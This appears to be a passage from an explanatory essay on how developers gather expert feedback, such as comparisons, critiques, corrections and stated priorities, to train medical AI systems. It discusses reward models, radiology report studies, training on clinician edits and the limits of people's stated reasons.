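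Even the 31% figure holds only if the missing information caused the whole difference. The researchers didn't add facts to some questions and leave them out of others, so the incomplete questions may have differed from the complete ones in other ways. For example, physicians may find it harder to judge whether a reply asks for the right information than whether it recommends an ambulance. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would have changed their own answers. And the physicians judged single replies against criteria, so the figures for pairwise comparisons could be different. A direct test would be to show the dabigatran comparison to two groups of physicians and give only one group a kidney test result.

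### Giving the missing fact to a reward model

A reward model also has to use the missing fact once it has it. Pitis and colleagues call their approach context-aware preference modeling. It first specifies or infers the context, then judges which reply is better in that context. A physics student who asks why the sky is blue may want an account of how light scatters, while a five-year-old needs a comparison with a flashlight.

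The researchers show how errors in the two steps combine. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two replies and D the model's estimate of it. If c is the true context and g is the context the model guesses, then

|Δ(c) − D(g)| ≤ |Δ(c) − D(c)| + |D(c) − D(g)|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if given the context, and the second is the effect of assuming the wrong context. Suppose the patient has weak kidneys, so the two-day reply is 3 points worse and Δ is −3. Given this fact, the model would estimate −2.5, but without it the model assumes healthy kidneys and estimates +2. The total error is 5 points, of which 0.5 comes from imperfect medical judgment and 4.5 from the wrong assumption. For a model like this, a kidney test result would help far more than additional comparisons.

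To test whether models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better reply depends entirely on the context. One pair has two essays about pineapple on pizza. The first is better if the essay should include nutritional facts and history, and the second if it should discuss the economic impact. Some contexts were one-sentence criteria like these. Others were scenarios, such as a student preparing for a business competition, and the tested model had to infer what mattered.

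| Correct choices | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| The reward model after training on such reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People, on 100 examples | not tested | 97% | 95% |

Without context, the models did no better than chance. The gap between the last two columns matters for medicine because a patient's record is more like a scenario than a criterion. It might include a kidney test result but not the fact that this result calls for a longer break from dabigatran. Training closed most of that gap, but the test examples came from the same process as the training examples and were designed to be easy for people to judge.

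Models also sometimes failed to follow a context that should have changed their choices. In another test, the instructions asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor replies higher, which should have reversed most of its usual choices. The smaller instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 still chose the reply that people had originally preferred in 69.8% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, and GPT-4 Turbo did so in 39.3%. Both models are from 2024, and current ones may follow such instructions better. A developer can check by reversing the decisive fact in a few comparisons and seeing whether the scores reverse too.

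A model can also infer some kinds of context from a person's earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues created five imaginary users and had GPT-4 Turbo describe each one after seeing a few of that user's preferences. With no description, the trained reward model predicted 52.8% of the users' other preferences. With a description based on 32 preferences, it predicted 76.2%, close to the 80.3% it achieved with the users' real profiles. A system could learn this way that a patient likes short explanations, but that preference doesn't indicate how well the patient's kidneys work.

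### When the answer depends on other decisions

Sometimes the missing fact is what the system will do in other cases. Suppose a clinic has 20 same-day appointments and 200 patients write to it each morning. For almost any one patient, a physician may prefer the reply "come in today" to "come in tomorrow". A system that learns from those comparisons will invite all 200. The physician never wanted that, but compared replies for only one patient at a time.

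Flanigan and Si call a priority "inseparable" if what it favors in one case can depend on what happens in others. Two examples are proportionality, which aims to give each group a certain share, and equal treatment, which requires the same decision for people who differ only in a protected characteristic such as race. Reward models and similar methods cannot represent such priorities because they assume that every answer can be scored on its own.

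Their simplest example has two cases. Imagine that someone has to allocate two identical machines between two clinics, North and South. North is slightly larger, so the person wants it to get 55% of the machines over time and South to get 45%. One way to score an allocation is

−[(North's share − 0.55)² + (South's share − 0.45)²],

so that a score of 0 is perfect.

| Allocation | Score |
|---|---|
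| Both machines to North | −0.405 |
| One machine each | −0.005 |
| Both machines to South | −0.605 |

The person wants each clinic to have one machine, but in a pairwise comparison they choose only which clinic gets the first machine. If the second goes to South, giving the first to North improves the score by 0.60. If the second goes to North, giving the first to South improves it by 0.40. Someone who doesn't know where the second machine will go, and gives both possibilities equal weight, will lean toward North because 0.60 is more than 0.40. The same reasoning applies to the second machine, so the person answers "North" both times. A program that treats the two answers as separate preferences will give both machines to North, an allocation the person would reject.

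More comparisons wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a rule that simply favors North fits all of them. The person prefers North for one machine if South gets the other, and South if North gets the other, so in a CP-net each machine would be the other's parent. The missing fact is where the other machine goes, and unlike a kidney test result, it doesn't exist until somebody decides it.

The problem is worse if the person wants an exactly equal split, because the reasons for North and South cancel out and any minor consideration decides every answer. Suppose two people, one of whom is the respondent's cousin, need the two machines at home. The respondent gives equality 90% of the weight and family 10%. Equality scores 1 if each person gets a machine and 0 otherwise, and family scores the share of machines that go to the cousin. Giving each person a machine is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or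 0.95, while giving the cousin both is worth 0.1. But when asked about each machine separately, the respondent picks the cousin both times, because equality favors neither person until the other machine has an owner. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out like this in every comparison, no method can recover its weight from any number of such comparisons alone.

These results are mathematical, and the researchers didn't test whether people answer this way. The two-machine example depends on the respondent giving equal weight to every possible decision about the other machine. A real respondent might assume that other cases will follow current practice, or refuse to answer until told where the other machine is going. Many medical questions are close to separable. For example, the right number of days off dabigatran for one patient doesn't depend on the advice another patient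 gets. The risk is greatest when patients compete for something scarce or fairness between groups matters.

In such cases, the expert needs to see the other decisions. A developer could ask the physician to allocate all 20 appointments among the 200 patients, or to compare two complete sets of invitations. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities first, then using those priorities to interpret their comparisons. They leave the details to future work. The developer would have to find out what the person considers fair before turning a sentence such as "each clinic should get its fair share" into a formula.

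## Critiques, corrections and stated reasons

A physician can name a missing fact, or describe a better answer, only if the form has room for it. Suppose she sees the two replies that tell the dabigatran patient to stop the drug 10 or 30 days before the colonoscopy, and she can write whatever she likes. A critique, which is a written statement of what is wrong or right with an output and why, might contain all of this:

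| What the physician writes | What the developer learns |
|---|---|
| "Ten days is far too long" | Where the error is |
| "The patient could have a stroke" | How serious it is |
| "It depends on the kidneys, and I can't see a test result" | Which fact is missing |
| "Ask for the result, then give two to four days" | A better answer than either reply |

A choice between the replies records none of this, and a rating of 2 out of 9 records only that something is badly wrong. The physician could also correct the 10-day reply herself. Her correction would show where the error is and what should replace it, but not how serious it was, because changing "10" to "2" looks no bigger than fixing a typo.

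### What radiologists' corrections revealed

Tanno and colleagues (2025) collected both preferences and corrections in *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*. They built an AI system that writes reports on chest X-rays. Radiologists compared its reports with clinicians' reports for the same patients, without knowing which was which, and could call the two equivalent. In a separate task, radiologists looked for errors in the reports, wrote corrections and said whether each error was clinically significant.

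The preferences were encouraging. According to *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, at least half of the raters considered the AI report equal or better in 170 of 303 cases (56.1%) in one dataset and 233 of 300 (77.7%) in another. The first dataset came from intensive care and the second from other inpatients and outpatients. For the second group, the corrections gave this picture:

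| Reports with a clinically significant error | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both reports | 24.8% |
| Only the AI report | 22.8% |
| Only the clinician's report | 14.0% |
| Neither report | 38.4% |

Of the AI reports, 47.6% contained a clinically significant error. If the two tasks covered much the same cases, in at least a quarter of them most raters judged the AI report no worse than the clinician's even though it contained such an error. It was also impossible to tell from preferences which cases belonged in the first row, where a radiologist should have signed neither report.

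*Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, another review, gives the study's averages as 0.29 clinically significant errors per AI report and 0.10 per original. Those averages must be based on a different way of counting errors, because errors in 47.6% of reports would mean an average of at least 0.48 per report. In both sets of figures, clinically significant errors are more frequent in the AI reports, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

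Newer systems may have narrowed the gap between AI and radiologists. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, nine radiologists reviewed 600 studies and found critical errors at rates of 4.6% for AI reports and 3.0% for the originals, which the researchers call comparable. The radiologists judged 97.4% of sentences acceptable in the AI reports and 97.8% in the originals. A count of acceptable sentences gives a missed tumor the same weight as a trivial error, so it can't replace a judgment of severity.

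Knowing where a system makes errors can also help a developer fix it. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* describes a system that reports on X-ray films of the heart's arteries. Readers rated 24% of its reports unacceptable, compared with 12% of those by the doctors who did the procedures. Invented findings were about equally common in both. Almost all the unacceptable AI reports missed a severe narrowing near the start of a major artery, where the system's settings were chosen especially to avoid false alarms. A developer who knows this can adjust the settings for those arteries, but couldn't tell what to change from the 24% figure alone.

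### Training on a corrected answer

A developer can use a single correction in several ways. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare them for an AI writing assistant whose users edit its drafts:

- As a demonstration, the edited version is a text for the system to imitate.
- As a preference pair, the edited version is the chosen reply and the draft is the rejected one.
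- As a cost, the amount of editing measures how bad the draft was.

The choice between imitating a corrected draft and treating it as half of a preference pair matters most when people fix only part of the draft. Suppose the physician changes "10 days" to "2 days" but leaves a clumsy paragraph above it. A system that imitates the result also learns the clumsy paragraph. In a preference pair, the text before the first change is identical in both versions, so it cancels out of the formula and the system doesn't learn from it. But a preference pair, like any comparison, doesn't show that the better version is fit to send, whereas a demonstration does if the physician was willing to send it.

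Misra and colleagues express the risk of imitation as an inequality. If every edit has at least a probability γ of producing the ideal reply, then under their assumptions

(distance from ideal after editing) ≤ (1 − γ) × (distance from ideal before editing),

where the distance is between the probabilities of the replies people get and those of an ideal system. If γ is 0.8, editing leaves at most a fifth of the original gap for the system to imitate. If γ is 0.1, it may leave nine-tenths.

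They tested this with a language model playing the user. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy every item on a hidden list of writing preferences, and a "weak" user fixed only a random few. After training, the researchers measured how much the strong user still had to edit, as a share of the draft's length:

| Training method | Summaries, strong edits | Summaries, weak edits | Emails, strong edits | Emails, weak edits |
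|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitating weak edits barely helped with summaries, which is consistent with the inequality. But no method was best in every case, and training on preference pairs made one system worse than no training. A developer should probably test both uses on held-out corrections before choosing. The edits concerned style, such as brevity or bullet points, so the results provide little evidence about factual errors.

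### When the expert knows more than the system

Medicine already produces many corrections, because clinicians edit AI-drafted notes before signing them. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient encounters recorded by a commercial note-taking product. They estimate that in more than 45% of the edited notes, the clinician had added information the system could not access, such as a recent test result. A system trained to imitate those edits may learn to make up test results.

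The researchers couldn't release real edits, so they built a test set from the records of 5,821 hospital admissions. Small language models drafted summaries of each stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what the patient's own clinician had written. After training on all the edits, one model's summaries overlapped more with the medical content of clinicians' summaries, with a score of 0.380, up from 0.253. But their accuracy, judged against the records the model had been given, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. The other two models' summaries also gained overlap and lost accuracy.

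Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 find the additions that the records didn't support and undo them before training. This kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners checked summaries for ten admissions. In eight, they judged the original model's summary better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on all edits. The model trained on filtered edits did as well as the original or better in nine. The sample is small and the edits were partly artificial, but the danger of training on unsupported additions doesn't depend on either.

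These unsupported additions are another case of the missing facts described in the previous section. If a physician adds "kidney function normal" to a reply about dabigatran, the system should learn to ask about kidney function, not to write that it is normal. The system can't learn this from the edited text alone, but it can if the physician includes a short note such as "I checked the chart."

### Critiques that guide a revision

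A critique can also help a system write a better answer, which then becomes training data. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected human data for this at Nvidia. For each response, three to five annotators wrote 50 to 250 words about how helpful it was and why. Different annotators then edited the response to follow the feedback. The data for training a feedback model cover 81,642 responses, of which 14,461 have a usable edit.

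Editors didn't receive responses that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful or not helpful at all. The unhelpful ones were left out because they needed a complete rewrite, so the edits only show how to repair answers that were already partly helpful. Some editors also ignored the feedback and made the changes they personally wanted. Wang and colleagues had those edits redone and used 3,274 examples to teach a model to tell good edits from bad ones.

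They trained one model to write feedback and another to revise answers in light of it. To see whether the feedback mattered, they also trained a reviser that never saw any. AI judges scored the results on a set of easy questions and a set of hard ones:

| Answer from a 70-billion-parameter model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Revised without feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 |
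| Revised with feedback | 64.4 | 86.4 |

Feedback helped only on the hard questions, and by little more than the margin of error, about 1.5 points. This fits the idea that any competent editor can polish the answer to an easy question but needs someone to point out what is wrong with the answer to a hard one. A larger version of the system, which drafted and revised many answers and picked the best, scored 92.7 on the hard questions. In a small check, people judged its answers better than the plain model's on 16 questions, about the same on 21 and worse on 7.

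The final step is to train the model to give the revised answer straight away. After this training, the model in the table improved its score on the hard questions from 85.0 to 88.4 without receiving any feedback at the time of use.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, explain why this step needs care. A model that only practices revising gets better at revising, but its first answers hardly improve. Their method therefore credits each revised answer to the original question, as though the model had never seen the critique. The strength of the lesson is

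(score of the revised answer) − (average score of the first attempts).

Suppose one of four first attempts is right and, after critiques, all four revisions are right. Each revision scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 better than the average first attempt, so the model learns from all of them. If the researchers had compared the revisions with one another, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing, even though the critiques had worked perfectly. Song and colleagues also trained models to predict the critique itself. Both methods did better than ordinary training on logic puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

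Human critiques can train AI judges too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that judges often pick the better answer for a poor reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. These 2025 models had only two options, so they could easily guess right. The researchers counted a critique as flawed if its main points didn't match those of a human critique, which may have excluded some different but valid reasons. Still, giving smaller judges extra reward for matching the human's points made them choose more accurately than rewarding the choice alone.

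### From many critiques to a list of criteria

Complaints that recur across many critiques can become criteria in a rubric. Jeong and colleagues took the first steps in this process by having a language model split each edited note into separate changes and describe what the clinician wanted from each, then grouping similar descriptions. Drawing also on earlier studies, they identified five kinds of clinical edit: correcting a fact, adding something omitted, condensing, changing how specific a statement is, and changing how confident it sounds.

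They used these categories to filter training data and didn't test them as a rubric. Their results do show that it is difficult to separate a general standard from one clinician's taste. GPT-5.5 matched the experts' majority verdict on this distinction for only 13 of 25 edits, and the three experts who judged each edit were unanimous on only 16. How often a complaint appears is also a poor guide to its importance. A fatal error may be mentioned in one critique out of a hundred, so an expert should read the rare complaints before a developer discards them.

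Developers can collect reasons along with comparisons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, and released more than 40,000 comparisons. But, as with HelpSteer2-Preference, the "neither response is valid" answers are missing, because the researchers removed every pair that any annotator had marked that way. The reasons given for those pairs would be the most useful for finding the threshold of acceptability.

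### Saying what to change about an example

Recommender systems used critiques long before computers could process free text. In example critiquing, the system shows an option and the user states what should be different. Entree, a 1990s guide to Chicago restaurants, suggested a restaurant with buttons to ask for one that was, for example, cheaper, nicer or quieter. Pressing one brought up a similar restaurant that differed in the requested way. Users did not have to describe an ideal restaurant in advance or choose between two bad ones.

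Later systems stored the critiques. If someone looking for an apartment says that the rent is too high and the commute too long, the system adds a penalty for each and ranks all the apartments again. People may still leave out preferences that no example has brought to mind. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, addressed this by also showing options that would be ideal if the user had a preference they hadn't stated. A person who sees an apartment with a balcony may realize that they want one. These suggestions raised users' chance of finding their favorite option by up to 78%.

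Such systems could search only a fixed catalog with listed features, whereas a language model can write the option that the critique describes. A physician could say "shorter, and mention the risk of stroke", then critique each new version until she has one she would send. The final reply needn't resemble either of the first two drafts, and each round also produces a preference pair. She may stop at a slightly improved version of a poor draft, so it helps to start from two quite different ones.

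### Stating priorities in words

A physician's critique of one reply may reflect something they want from every reply. Flanigan and Si propose asking for such priorities and outline how this could work. The person first describes in words how the system should and shouldn't behave, which gives an initial list of priorities. They then answer comparisons and explain their choices. If an explanation reveals a new priority, the program adds it to the list and reinterprets all the earlier answers.

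Suppose a physician's list contains clarity and completeness, and she prefers a short reply that is 0.2 points better on clarity and 0.5 points worse on completeness. If we leave aside the thresholds for indecision, her choice means that

0.2 × (weight on clarity) ≥ 0.5 × (weight on completeness),

so clarity must matter at least two and a half times as much as completeness. Asked why, she says that the short reply sends the patient to the clinic. The program adds "involve the clinic" as a priority, on which the short reply is 0.6 points better:

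0.2 × (clarity) + 0.6 × (involving the clinic) ≥ 0.5 × (completeness).

Equal weights now satisfy the inequality, and the program no longer has to conclude that she cares little about completeness.

Stated priorities can also explain choices that depend on other decisions. If someone has said that the North clinic should get 55% of the machines, a program needn't infer from two answers of "North" that the clinic should get both machines. The program would still have to ask directly about the importance of priorities that cancel out in every comparison.

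Flanigan and Si haven't tested the proposal on people. A person's list of priorities may also change, since some people interviewed about kidney patients changed their minds partway through about which features should count. The program would have to let users remove priorities as well as add them.

### The cost in expert time

Writing takes longer than clicking, and Wang, Wang and colleagues say that the high cost of human critiques makes them hard to collect at scale. But when an expert has a lot to read, writing may take up only a small part of the time. Jeong and colleagues' nurse practitioners spent an average of 18 minutes judging each edit and 20 minutes on each comparison of two hospital summaries, although neither task required a written explanation. Writing a sentence about what was wrong would have added little to that, whereas it could easily double the time spent on a three-sentence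 reply about dabigatran.

Developers can save expert time by using edits that experts make anyway, or by asking for reasons on only a sample of answers. Wang and colleagues trained a model on a limited number of human critiques to predict how well an AI judge's critique would match a human's. Using its predictions for the remaining data worked about as well as having human critiques for all of it. It is still unclear whether an hour of critiques is more useful than an hour of comparisons. A fair test would have one group of physicians write critiques and another make comparisons for the same amount of time, then compare the systems trained on each group's answers.

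### Reasons that didn't drive the judgment

People can be wrong about why they chose something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

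A physician may likewise prefer a reply because it is longer and then praise its completeness. This does limited harm to a critique of a single reply, because a colleague can check whether 10 days is too long, whatever made the physician notice it. Unlike the shoppers, the physician also usually has real differences to report.

The objection is more serious for Flanigan and Si's proposal, because the program interprets every choice through the stated priorities. If length drives the choices but isn't on the list, the program will attribute them to a listed priority such as completeness. Asking for reasons during the task may help. Ericsson and Simon argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report their current thoughts more reliably than they explain past behavior. A developer can also test a reason by changing only the feature the physician named. If she says she rejected a reply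 because it lacked a stroke warning, the developer can add the warning and show her the revised reply. If she still rejects it, the missing warning wasn't the whole reason.

### Turning words into a score

Even a sincere and accurate critique has to pass through a model that may misread it. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured this on 49 examples by asking language models whether an AI judge's critique was sound. In one version the models decided for themselves, and in the other they compared its main points with a human critique:

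| Model | Correct without a human critique | Correct with one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

The human critique helped every model a great deal, which shows that much of its content survived the translation. But GPT-5 mini, which the researchers used for training because it was cheaper, still got about one example in seven wrong. A scoring rule that only rewards a judge for covering the human's points encourages it to list every possible complaint, so the researchers also penalized points the human hadn't made.

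Flanigan and Si accept that a program will lose something when it turns a stated priority into a formula. They reply that people probably don't have exact numbers in mind, and that an approximate version of someone's own priorities may be more faithful than a single score that leaves some of them out. They suggest that the program track what is uncertain and ask again when the answer would change a decision. If a physician wants replies to "involve the clinic", the program could show her one reply that gives a phone number and another that tells the patient to wait for a call, and ask whether both count.
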